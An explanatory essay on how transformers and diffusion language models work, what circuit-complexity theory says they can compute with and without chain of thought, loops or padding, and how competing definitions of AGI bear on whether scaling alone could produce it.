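# Transformers, Diffusion Models and Whether Scaling Alone Can Produce General Intelligence

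## What are transformers and diffusion models, and what would "only scaling" mean?

A transformer is a type of neural network. Diffusion is a way of training a neural network and generating text, images or other data with it. Nearly all leading AI systems use one or both. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now use it. Diffusion became the standard way of generating images and video, and has more recently spread to text.

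Developers improve such systems in part by scaling them, which means building larger networks and training them on more data with more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether further scaling would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full breadth of human mental abilities, or whether AGI needs some component that present systems lack. They disagree partly about the mathematical question of what these networks can compute at all, and partly about what AGI means, which people can dispute even when they accept the same measurements.

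### How a transformer writes a sentence

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It can split the sentence "The dog slept because it was tired." into eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model also needs information about each token's position, because otherwise it would process the sentence and a shuffled version of it in much the same way.

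The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. For attention, the layer multiplies every vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v for each position. The weight that position i gives to position j is

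a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all positions m that i may draw on. The output at position i is the average of the values v_j under these weights. Suppose that for "it" the scores q · k / √d come to 0 for "The", 3 for "dog", 1 for "slept", 0 for "because" and 1 for "it" itself. (The numbers are invented; in a real model they follow from the learned matrices.) The formula then gives "dog" a weight of about 73%, and the new vector at "it" carries mostly information from "dog". A layer runs many such calculations side by side, each with its own matrices.

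In this example, "it" drew only on itself and the four tokens before it. A causal mask enforces that limit by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. "Dog" therefore cannot draw on "it", which comes later in the sentence. The mask matters most in training. In a single run over the sentence, the model makes seven predictions at once ("dog" from "The", "slept" from "The dog", and so on), and without the mask it would have access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. A transformer processes all positions of a training text in parallel, whereas older recurrent networks had to process them one at a time.

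A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The dog slept because it was", the model might give 40% to "tired" and 10% to "cold". The program picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the network again. A model that writes one token at a time, each based on those before it, is called autoregressive. It needs one forward pass per token. If the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call chain of thought, those steps become input to every later pass.

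Designers fix the number of layers when they build the network. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process but adds no layers.

### How diffusion works

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion as two processes, forward and reverse. The forward process corrupts a training example step by step until only noise remains. A network learns the reverse process, which undoes the corruption. To create something new, the program starts from fresh noise and applies the network repeatedly, and each application is called a denoising step. For an image, the noise is Gaussian, meaning that every pixel shifts by a small random amount drawn from a bell curve.

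Words do not allow this, because there is no token that is "dog" plus a small random amount. The most common substitute is to blank tokens out. During training, the program draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and blanks each token with probability t. At t = 0.5 about half of the eight tokens disappear, and the network might receive "The ___ slept ___ it was ___ ___". It has to predict the originals. Training maximises the average of

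(1/t) · log p(x | z_t)

where x is the intact sentence, z_t is the version with blanks, and the factor 1/t corrects for how many tokens are missing. This average is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the whole sentence, so researchers can compare masked diffusion models with autoregressive ones on the same scale. Google's BERT, a well-known language model from 2018, already learned by filling in blanks, but at a fixed rate. The random rate is what turns the exercise into a generator, since the network practises on every stage between an empty line and a finished one.

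To write, a masked diffusion model starts with eight blanks and predicts all of them. The program keeps a few of the predictions, often the most confident, and repeats the process for the remaining blanks. The model may settle "dog" and "tired" before "because", and it can use words on both sides of a gap. These models are fast because the number of forward passes depends on the number of rounds, not the length of the text.

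A second kind of noise for text replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, as in "The dog copper because it was seven." With this kind of noise, the model can still change any position at any step. Plain masked diffusion never changes a token once it has filled it in, so developers who want the model to revise its text have to add a step that masks some tokens again.

Kuleshov and colleagues state that diffusion specifies how to train and sample from a model but leaves the architecture open. They mention a transformer for text and a state-space model, another type of sequence network, for DNA. Early image generators mostly used convolutional networks, and many later ones use transformers. Two recent language models show how closely diffusion and autoregressive models are related. Google made Gemma Diffusion, which has 26 billion parameters, by further training one of its existing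 autoregressive models. NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion can generate text by either method with a single set of weights. Diffusion is therefore an alternative to autoregressive generation, while transformers are an alternative to recurrent, convolutional and state-space networks. Some designs combine both methods of generation by writing blocks of text in order and denoising within each block.

### Serial depth

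Adding processors speeds up some computations and leaves others almost as slow as before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently of one another. In a hard one, each entry depends on others, so the solver must follow a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much computation in total as one hard puzzle. But a hundred people can split a hundred easy puzzles and finish in the time it takes to solve one, while a hundred people working on one hard puzzle mostly wait for each other. Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must come one after another, however many processors there are.

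Complexity theorists make this precise with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. The size of a circuit is its number of gates and measures total work. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output and measures serial time. For a given problem, theorists ask how the depth must grow with the input length n while the size stays polynomial, meaning below some fixed power of n. They group problems into classes by the answer, and each class in this table contains the ones above it.

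| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Deciding whether more than half of the input bits are 1 |
| NC1 | Two-input gates, with depth that grows like log n | Following a ball under five cups through n shuffles |
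| NC | Depth that grows like some power of log n | Deciding whether any route connects two stations in a rail network |
| P | An ordinary computer, in a polynomial number of steps | Working out the output of a given circuit on a given input |

(The comparison assumes that one simple program can draw up the circuit for any input length.)

The cup game is a shallow problem, even though it looks sequential. Processors can combine a thousand shuffles in parallel instead of replaying them in order. One processor combines shuffles 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while another combines 3 and 4, the next round merges the results in pairs, and about ten rounds are enough. No such shortcut is known for the last problem in the table, the Circuit Value Problem. It is P-complete, so every problem in P translates efficiently into it, and a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem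 in P. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, the union of all threshold-circuit classes whose depth is a power of log n, which is the same class as NC.

TC0 circuits are provably more powerful than AC0 circuits. In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, showed that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, that is, whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. A TC0 circuit can, by testing for every odd number k at once whether exactly k bits are 1. The separations above TC0 are unproven. Liu and colleagues write that each threshold class is widely believed to be strictly smaller than the next, and that all of them together are believed to be strictly smaller than P. They list the existence of inherently serial problems in P as an assumption.

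Researchers have proved that a forward pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision stays within TC0. Combined with the ladder, this suggests that no single pass can solve the cup game for every number of shuffles, however wide the network is. The conclusion depends on TC0 and NC1 being different classes, which no one has proved.

Arguments of this type have three further limits. First, the complexity classes describe problems that grow without bound, and a network with a hundred layers may handle every instance that anyone needs. Second, the classes describe the worst case. Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may solve most practical instances or give a good enough approximation. Third, the arguments concern expressivity, which is what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, and don't show whether training would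 find that setting. Extra width can sometimes replace depth, though often only by making the network exponentially larger.

### Definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. People still disagree about what it means, and three definitions in current use measure quite different things.

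OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the skill of its thinking. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weight them equally and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people to measure them. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human.

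A machine could meet one of these definitions and fail another. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and specialised economic know-how, so a system with a perfect score on their tests might still be unable to do construction work. A large group of specialised agents might outperform people at most paid work and yet remember nothing from one day to the next.

The published results diverge in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. These scores are from October 2025 and cover no models released since. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's current benchmark, tests systems on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on it, and in one configuration it needed fewer actions than the median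 tested human on 96% of the levels. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic had scored above 97%. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, while its definition of AGI covers any human skill. The evidence is more mixed for the economic definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's own figures for Astra: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automated work.

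Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Their statements were hard to check because, as AGI Society points out, neither named a definition or a test.

How AGI is defined can settle in advance whether scaling could produce it. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports two opposite views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came with the first large language models, because predicting the next word demands broad knowledge and makes an unlimited range of tasks possible. If he is right, scaling has already produced AGI. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says that a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person and learn better. By his standard, needing so much training data is itself a defect, so adding more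 could not help.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard because human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead. The objection has some force as a point about the word "general", but it matters less to the practical question of whether machines can do what people do.

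Another choice is whether to test the bare network or the whole system, including its built-in tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, based on what the systems accomplish, regardless of how. Burnell and colleagues want the whole system tested. They accept the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing only the bare network will reveal more missing abilities.

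### Three views on scaling

"Scaling is enough" can mean two things, and the difference matters more than the slogan suggests.

On the strict scaling view, the present recipe with more computing power and data will lead to AGI. The view gains support whenever an ability that is absent from one model appears in a larger model of the same design, trained in the same way. It loses support when an ability stays flat while others rise. For example, in the scores reported by Hendrycks and colleagues, the total more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Two models are a small sample, but the result has a plausible explanation. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before release, and making the model larger doesn't change that. The theorems on circuit depth weaken the strict view less than they may seem to, because the present recipe already includes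 chain of thought, which adds serial steps without changing the network.

The broad scaling view keeps the present components and allows new training methods, memory and tools around them. It gains support when changing what surrounds a network closes a gap in performance without changing the network itself. In a clear example from ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra was tested at its highest effort setting on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights in two runs. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 98.6% when the software preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The view would lose support if such additions stopped improving performance, for example if an assistant with months of notes and a good search tool still repeated mistakes that a new employee stops making within a week. Continual learning is a good place to look for such a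 failure. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which applies the definition of AGI from Hendrycks and colleagues, names continual learning and visual processing as the largest remaining challenges.

On the new-component view, AGI needs an architecture or a learning method that present systems lack. The essay *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* takes this view. It lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability as basic research problems, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is now too strong for data efficiency and generalization, because Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, though only games with closed rules. Failures of present systems support the new-component view only weakly, because the training may be at fault. The support would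 be much stronger if a different kind of network or learning rule succeeded where a transformer with memory and tools had failed with the same computing power. A system built like present ones that met a demanding definition of AGI would refute the view.

It is hard to test which of the three views is right, for two reasons. First, people stop counting a component as new once a leading system contains it. Gemma Diffusion, for instance, passes internal vectors from one denoising step to the next, which the original transformer did not do, and few people would now call that connection a missing ingredient of intelligence. Supporters of the new-component view therefore have to name their component in advance, or every success can be counted as present technology afterwards. Second, Burnell and colleagues note that developers often do not disclose how new systems work and that the parts may not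 be easy to separate. If such a system met one of the definitions, outsiders could confirm the score and still not know which view it supported.

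## What can a transformer compute, with and without written intermediate steps?

In a slightly harder version of the cup game, the task is to give the final order of all five cups, labelled A to E, after a list of n shuffles. Five cups have 120 possible orders and 120 possible shuffles, so a language model needs only 240 distinct tokens to give each order and each shuffle its own token.

Replaying the shuffles one by one takes n steps, while merging them in pairs takes about log2(n) rounds. For 1,024 shuffles, merging takes ten rounds, and both methods use about a thousand small operations in total. A transformer answering in a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which seems too few for either method once n is large enough. This doesn't rule out a cleverer method, so researchers turned to circuit theory to argue that none exists.

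### Why a single forward pass stays within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 circuits can compute everything a fixed-depth transformer computes in one pass. Their main assumption is that, for an input of n tokens, each vector inside the network has at most c·log2(n) bits, where c is a constant. For 1,024 shuffles, the limit is 10c bits. A vector of that size can record a position in the list but not the whole list, so the network has to spread the work over many positions. The proof builds the circuit piece by piece.

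1. A function of c·log2(n) bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can store it as a lookup table. The circuit has one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each bit of the output. With NOT gates in front, its depth is 3 and its size is polynomial.
2. One such table turns each token and its position into a starting vector.
3. For every pair of positions, another table computes the attention weight before normalisation. All pairs run in parallel, so this adds only 3 to the depth.
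4. Attention has to add up n weights at each position. This step needs the majority gates, and a TC0 circuit can do it in some fixed depth s.
5. A table divides each weight by that sum and multiplies it into the vector (depth 3). The circuit adds up the n results (depth s), and a last table does the work of the feed-forward part (depth 3).

One layer therefore has depth 9 + 2s, and a network of d layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. With 32 layers, the depth is 291 + 64s whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million, since a longer input only makes the circuit wider.

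The lookup tables work for any attention formula whose inputs and outputs are short enough, so switching to another such formula doesn't avoid the bound. Merrill and Sabharwal also conjecture that every architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits, which they call the "parallelism tradeoff". Parallelism makes training at massive scale possible, so they regard this as a potential weakness of scaling itself. They mention that the restriction might help learning by narrowing the functions a network can settle on, but they have no evidence for that.

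Applying the bound to the cups requires one more theorem. In 1986 David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1, the next class up from TC0, can be translated into a question about a list of shuffles of five items. (Five is the smallest number for which this works. Shuffles of four cups have a simpler algebraic structure, and TC0 circuits can handle them.) If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the five-cup problem for every n, all of NC1 would therefore lie inside TC0. The argument that it can't depends on the unproved belief that NC1 is larger than TC0. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still listed as open whether TC0 equals P, which contains NC1. The prominent complexity proofs of that autumn dealt with other classes and did not settle the question.

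### What fixed precision takes away

In practice, models compute with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers however long the text is, which makes them weaker in theory than models whose precision grows with the input. For example, if a number format goes no higher than 15, a running total of ones stops at 15, so the sum is the same for 20 ones as for 21. Averaging n values equally has a similar problem, because each value's weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough.

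*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with fixed precision can compute only what AC0 circuits, which lack majority gates, can compute. The proof models addition as computers perform it, rounding after every step, so the running total can take only a fixed number of values. Rounded addition also preserves order, because adding the same number to two totals never reverses which is larger. Repeatedly adding the same number so cannot make the total alternate between two values, as it would have to do to keep track of odd and even. By classical results on automata, AC0 circuits can therefore compute any such sum.

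For the cups, this result is stronger than the TC0 bound because it doesn't depend on a conjecture. A string of bits can be written as a list of moves, where each 1 means "swap the first two cups" and each 0 means "leave them alone". The final order then shows whether the number of 1s is odd, which AC0 circuits provably cannot determine. A one-pass transformer with fixed depth and precision therefore fails on long enough lists, even if its width grows as a power of n.

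The two bounds don't depend much on the details of the model. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that once the network has enough blank tokens, precision and depth are the main factors in what it can compute, and extra width, or precision beyond log n bits, adds nothing. Their results cover ordinary softmax attention as well as the idealised kind that theorists often use. But Li and colleagues point out that the TC0 bound for growing precision is still open for floating-point numbers if the network rounds after every addition.

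### How many layers are enough

"Long enough" could mean a hundred shuffles or far more than would ever come up in practice. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) constructs transformers that succeed on lists up to a given length. A network with 32 layers, as in some models with seven or eight billion parameters, can handle up to 107 items, and one with 80 layers can handle about 440,000. That is roughly four more layers for each doubling of the list, so about 45 layers would be enough for 1,024 shuffles. Some setting of the weights certainly works at these lengths, and a better construction might handle longer lists.

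Width is a poor substitute for depth because, under the usual conjecture, a network of fixed depth needs a width that grows faster than any power of n. This matters for scaling because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in what they can compute in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks on hard problems of this kind and found that the depth needed to train them successfully grew in proportion to log n, closely matching the theory.

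### Limits on combining facts

The cups puzzle combines many small tables, but a network can also struggle to combine two large ones. A prompt might list the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each mother, and ask for the profession of John's mother. To answer, the model has to compose two functions, f(g(x)), where g gives a person's mother and f gives the mother's profession.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably when

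n · log2(n) > H(d + 1)p

where H is the number of attention heads, d the length of the vector that each head outputs, and p the number of bits per number. Their proof uses three imaginary people. Faye has the table for f, Grace has the table for g, and Xavier has to work out the answer. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can simply tell him g(x). Faye doesn't know which entry he will need, so she has to send her whole table. There are n^n possible tables, and distinguishing them takes n · log2(n) bits. If she sends fewer, two different tables produce the same message, and Xavier cannot always be right.

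Tokens in an attention head are in the same situation. The head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums over tokens. Together, the tokens that describe f contribute one vector to the numerator and one number to the denominator, which makes (d + 1)p bits per head. With 32 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, the total is 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies when there are about 5,300 people or more. For large n, the minimum error rate it guarantees on random tables approaches one third. The theorem doesn't rule out tracking two shuffles of five cups, because any function on five items can be described in fewer than 12 bits.

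The theorem covers only one layer. With two layers, the first can find the name of John's mother and the second can look up her profession. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the argument to any fixed number of layers L, and were the first to do so without relying on an unproved conjecture. In their task, L functions form a chain, and each takes the previous result and one new item from the question. The prompt describes the functions in reverse order of use. Because of the causal mask, the tokens that describe the last function never receive the earlier results, so the tokens at the end of the prompt have to gather the values one layer at a time.

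Chen, Peng and Wu prove that a network with L layers fails at this task if Hdp is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L), but a very small network with L + 1 layers succeeds. Without the causal mask, about log L layers are enough, much as merging shuffles in pairs reduces the number of rounds needed.

The condition on size makes the theorem irrelevant to real networks. For the layer in the example above, Hdp is 65,536, or 2^16. The theorem covers a one-layer network of that size only when the prompt has at least 2^256 tokens, and a two-layer network only from 2^4096 tokens. Its value is theoretical. Researchers had suspected that any such proof would first require a breakthrough on circuits, but Chen, Peng and Wu avoided the need for one by using the mask.

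### What chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that the TC0 bound no longer applies when a model can use its own output as input. Each token the model writes enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers again to work on an intermediate result. How much computational power this adds depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input.

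Li and colleagues use a counting argument to show that chains of about log n tokens add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. If each token can take two values, a chain of log2(n) tokens has only n possible forms, and with a larger vocabulary the number is still polynomial in n. A circuit can test every possible chain in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have written next. The computation therefore stays within TC0, or within AC0 at fixed precision. Ten written tokens can't replace the ten rounds of merging for the 1,024 shuffles, because the first round alone produces 512 results and a token can record only one.

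A transformer can solve the cups problem with a chain of n tokens. It writes down the current order after every shuffle, so each pass only has to combine the last order with the next shuffle, which a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries can do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for every regular language, which is a set of texts that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading from left to right.

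Transformers that write polynomially many intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in P. They can't solve problems outside P because an ordinary computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that they can solve every problem in P by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then uses attention to find its last visit there and retrieve the symbol it left. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention and slight changes to the masking and normalisation. According to the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers can simulate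 any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of written steps.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result at fixed precision. In their construction, each written token holds the value of one gate, so T tokens can evaluate a circuit of T gates. This also explains why, in an older experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered immediately. The dots lengthen the text but don't feed any intermediate results back into the bottom layer.

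The TC0 and AC0 bounds hold for every setting of the weights, so better training cannot overcome them. The chain-of-thought results guarantee only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Li and colleagues tested whether training finds them for the five cups problem, which they describe as composing permutations of five items. They trained small transformers from scratch on freshly generated lists. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one item out of five. With a chain that spelled out the order after each shuffle, even shallow networks learned the task.

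They also ruled out the simpler explanation that a chain helps only by giving the network more correct answers to learn from. In a control condition, they supplied the intermediate orders as training targets but did not let the network use them as input. The network still failed on the permutations, though this training was enough for shallow networks to add numbers modulo 7 on lists of reasonable length, a task that parallel circuits can do. However, the researchers wrote the correct chain for each example themselves, and neither the experiment nor the theorems establish that a model trained only on final answers would discover such a chain.

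In the dispute about scaling, someone who thinks that transformers need a new component to solve some problem in P cannot argue that the architecture rules out a solution, because a long enough chain of intermediate steps makes one possible. The argument has to be about how much computation the solution takes or whether a transformer can learn it. The amount of computation is a serious concern, since Merrill and Sabharwal themselves consider a polynomial number of passes through a large model likely to be impractical.

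### Adding depth without writing

Writing intermediate steps is slow because each token has to wait for the one before it. A looped transformer avoids this by sending its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it answers, which adds depth but no parameters. Developers can also append blank tokens, called padding, to the input as scratch space that each layer fills in parallel.

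*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that padding lets a transformer solve every problem in TC0, which is all that the TC0 bound allows. With n^k blanks, the network has one position for every way of choosing k places in the input. Each layer can then evaluate one more level of a logical formula about those places, including statements that something holds for most of them. Such formulas describe exactly the problems in TC0. Going beyond TC0 requires loops or written intermediate steps.

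| Addition to a fixed-depth transformer | Growth of dependent steps with input length n | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Blank tokens | None | TC0 |
| Blank tokens and loops in proportion to log n | log n | TC1, which includes the five cups |
| Blank tokens and loops up to any power of log n | A power of log n | NC |
| A written chain of polynomial length | A power of n | P |

The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) also describes padding as workspace and looping as sequential depth. Svete and colleagues show that, even at fixed precision, about log n loops are enough for a transformer to compute functions outside AC0 and solve the cups problem.

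For 1,024 shuffles, a looped network needs a number of loops proportional to 10, the base-2 logarithm of 1,024, while a model that writes out each order needs 1,024 forward passes. This makes loops the better choice for problems that allow merging. For other problems, the number of loops would have to grow as fast as the length of a written chain, so loops would no longer be faster. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that padding has had mixed results in practice, and their theorems don't guarantee that a network will learn to use the blanks. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same framework to masked diffusion models, treating each round as one loop, except that the model samples some tokens at random along the way.

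### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

The five cups are a mild case because a modest amount of extra depth removes the difficulty. Liu and colleagues focus on problems with no known shortcut of that kind. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important tasks, such as reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing. Their definition of "inherently serial" excludes the cups, but Li and colleagues use the term more loosely and include them.

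The simplest example is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and computes each new row from the one above. A cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. It becomes 0 if those three values, from left to right, are 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and that predicting a cell many rows down is P-complete. Unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, nobody can skip far ahead without computing the rows in between.

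In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of billiard balls that bounce off walls and one another. Since a suitable arrangement of balls can imitate any computer, a general method for predicting where the balls end up would also predict the output of any program. Liu and colleagues apply this to video generation. A model that keeps track of every object can update the scene one moment at a time. If it loses track of a ball behind a screen, it has to work out every collision since the ball was last visible, and a single forward pass may have too few layers for that. They suggest this is one reason generated videos often violate physics.

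School mathematics is a third case. A word problem is a network of small calculations in which later quantities depend on earlier ones. In general, this resembles the P-complete Circuit Value Problem. But the resemblance is weak evidence about actual exam questions, because school problems involve only a few calculations, and parallel methods can quickly evaluate even a long calculation if each intermediate result is used only once.

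The same reservation applies to the other examples. The proofs rely on arrangements designed to behave like a computer, and a typical box of colliding particles isn't arranged that way. Many practical questions can also be answered without knowing the exact state. An engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Liu and colleagues accept both points, so their hypothesis is best read as an empirical claim that enough of the problems people care about resemble the hard cases.

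Some of their evidence comes from trained systems. In one set of robot-control experiments, a network with eight layers of width 256 controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with four layers of width 4,096. In the board game Hex, programs played better when they searched more positions before a move, regardless of how long they had trained, and only programs that searched played perfectly. The Hex result is harder to interpret than the robot result, which compares depth with width directly, because searching more positions adds total computation as well as sequential steps.

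### One long chain or many short ones

When answering a question, a model can use a fixed budget of tokens for one long chain of thought or several short ones. The usual way to combine short chains is majority voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to keep its reasoning to a set length and found that, with the same number of tokens, longer chains consistently beat majority voting on average across four mathematics benchmarks (AMC, MATH, AIME and Olympiad-Bench). Liu and colleagues cite this result as support for their hypothesis, along with an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. In that experiment, accuracy kept rising as the chains grew longer, until they filled the model's context window, while accuracy with majority voting levelled off.

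In the cup example, suppose there are 1,024 shuffles and a budget of 1,024 tokens. One chain can replay the entire list, but if the budget is split into eight chains of 128 tokens, each gets through only the first eighth of the shuffles, and a vote among them doesn't help.

But the same example shows that voting is a weak test of parallel computing. Eight workers could each take a different eighth of the list, merge their results, and finish much sooner than one worker. In majority voting, each chain works through the whole problem without using another's results. Voting can correct a model's occasional errors, but it doesn't help if the model usually gets the answer wrong. The two experiments are good evidence that longer chains are a better use of tokens than repeated attempts. They don't establish that the questions are inherently serial, because neither compared a long chain with several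 chains that divided up the work.

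## Does the denoising process of a diffusion model add reasoning depth?

Majority voting makes poor use of parallel computing because the chains of thought never share results. A masked diffusion model can in principle do better, because it fills in many tokens per round and uses them as input to the next round, so it can divide up a problem and then combine the parts. It also runs its network many times before it finishes, which seems to add serial depth, as a chain of thought does. Theorists have proved that the extra rounds add almost nothing under one set of assumptions and a great deal under another. The assumptions differ in how accurate the model has to be, whether it has blank space for intermediate results, and whether it can choose which blanks to fill first.

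### Why an exact model gains nothing from more steps

Suppose a diffusion model receives 1,024 shuffles of the five cups and has to produce the final order. The shuffles stay fixed, while the answer starts as Gaussian noise and a 32-layer network denoises it in 1,000 steps. That makes 32,000 layers in sequence, far more than merging the shuffles in pairs requires. But Liu and colleagues prove that if one pass through the network is in TC0 and the network is accurate enough, the model can only solve problems in TC0, even with unlimited steps.

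The network's task is to supply the score, the direction in which a noisy point should move to become more probable. The proof starts from a bound by Gen Li and Yuling Yan (2024) on the distance between the distribution of the model's outputs and the true one:

error ≤ c · ( d · (log T)³ / T + ε · √(log T) )

Here T is the number of steps, c a constant, ε the network's average error in the score, and d the dimension of the set of correct outputs, meaning the number of independent ways a correct output can vary. For an exact network, ε is zero and the error falls roughly as d/T. The formula doesn't include the length of the input, so if 1,000 steps are enough for a hundred shuffles, they are also enough for a million, provided d stays the same.

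To turn this into a statement about circuits, Liu and colleagues choose a fixed T that keeps the error below one half for every input length. Running T passes in sequence gives a circuit T times as deep as the network, so its depth is also fixed. This circuit still uses random bits and sometimes gives a wrong answer, so they run many copies and take a majority vote. With enough copies, at least one choice of random bits gives the right answer on every input of a given length, and those bits can be built into the circuit. Finding them might take exponential time, so the theorem concerns a looser version of TC0, which only requires that suitable circuits exist.

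When only one output is correct, the exact score at any noise level short of pure noise reveals that output. A network that computes this score exactly therefore has to solve the whole problem almost at once, while the answer is still nearly all noise, which leaves no part of the problem for the later steps.

Some measurements are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues report that image generation stops improving at about 300 steps, that a model that estimates distances in pictures did about as well with 5 steps as with 100, and that a text diffusion model predicted text about equally well with 32 steps and with 1,024. But this is weak evidence about reasoning. Ordinary pictures and sentences seldom depend on a long calculation, so these averages would be about the same even if extra steps did help with the cups.

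### Where the theorem stops

The theorem doesn't apply if the dimension of the set of correct outputs grows too quickly with the input. Longer outputs alone don't raise this dimension. If the working for a list of shuffles can be written in only one way, the set is a single point, however many tokens the working takes. If the correct outputs vary in more and more independent ways as inputs get longer, the bound may require more steps. Liu and colleagues point out that their argument would then no longer rule out the model solving inherently serial problems, but that this wouldn't prove that it can.

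The theorem also fails if the network doesn't match the score closely enough. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) proves that a diffusion process that doesn't have to match any score can simulate any Turing machine.

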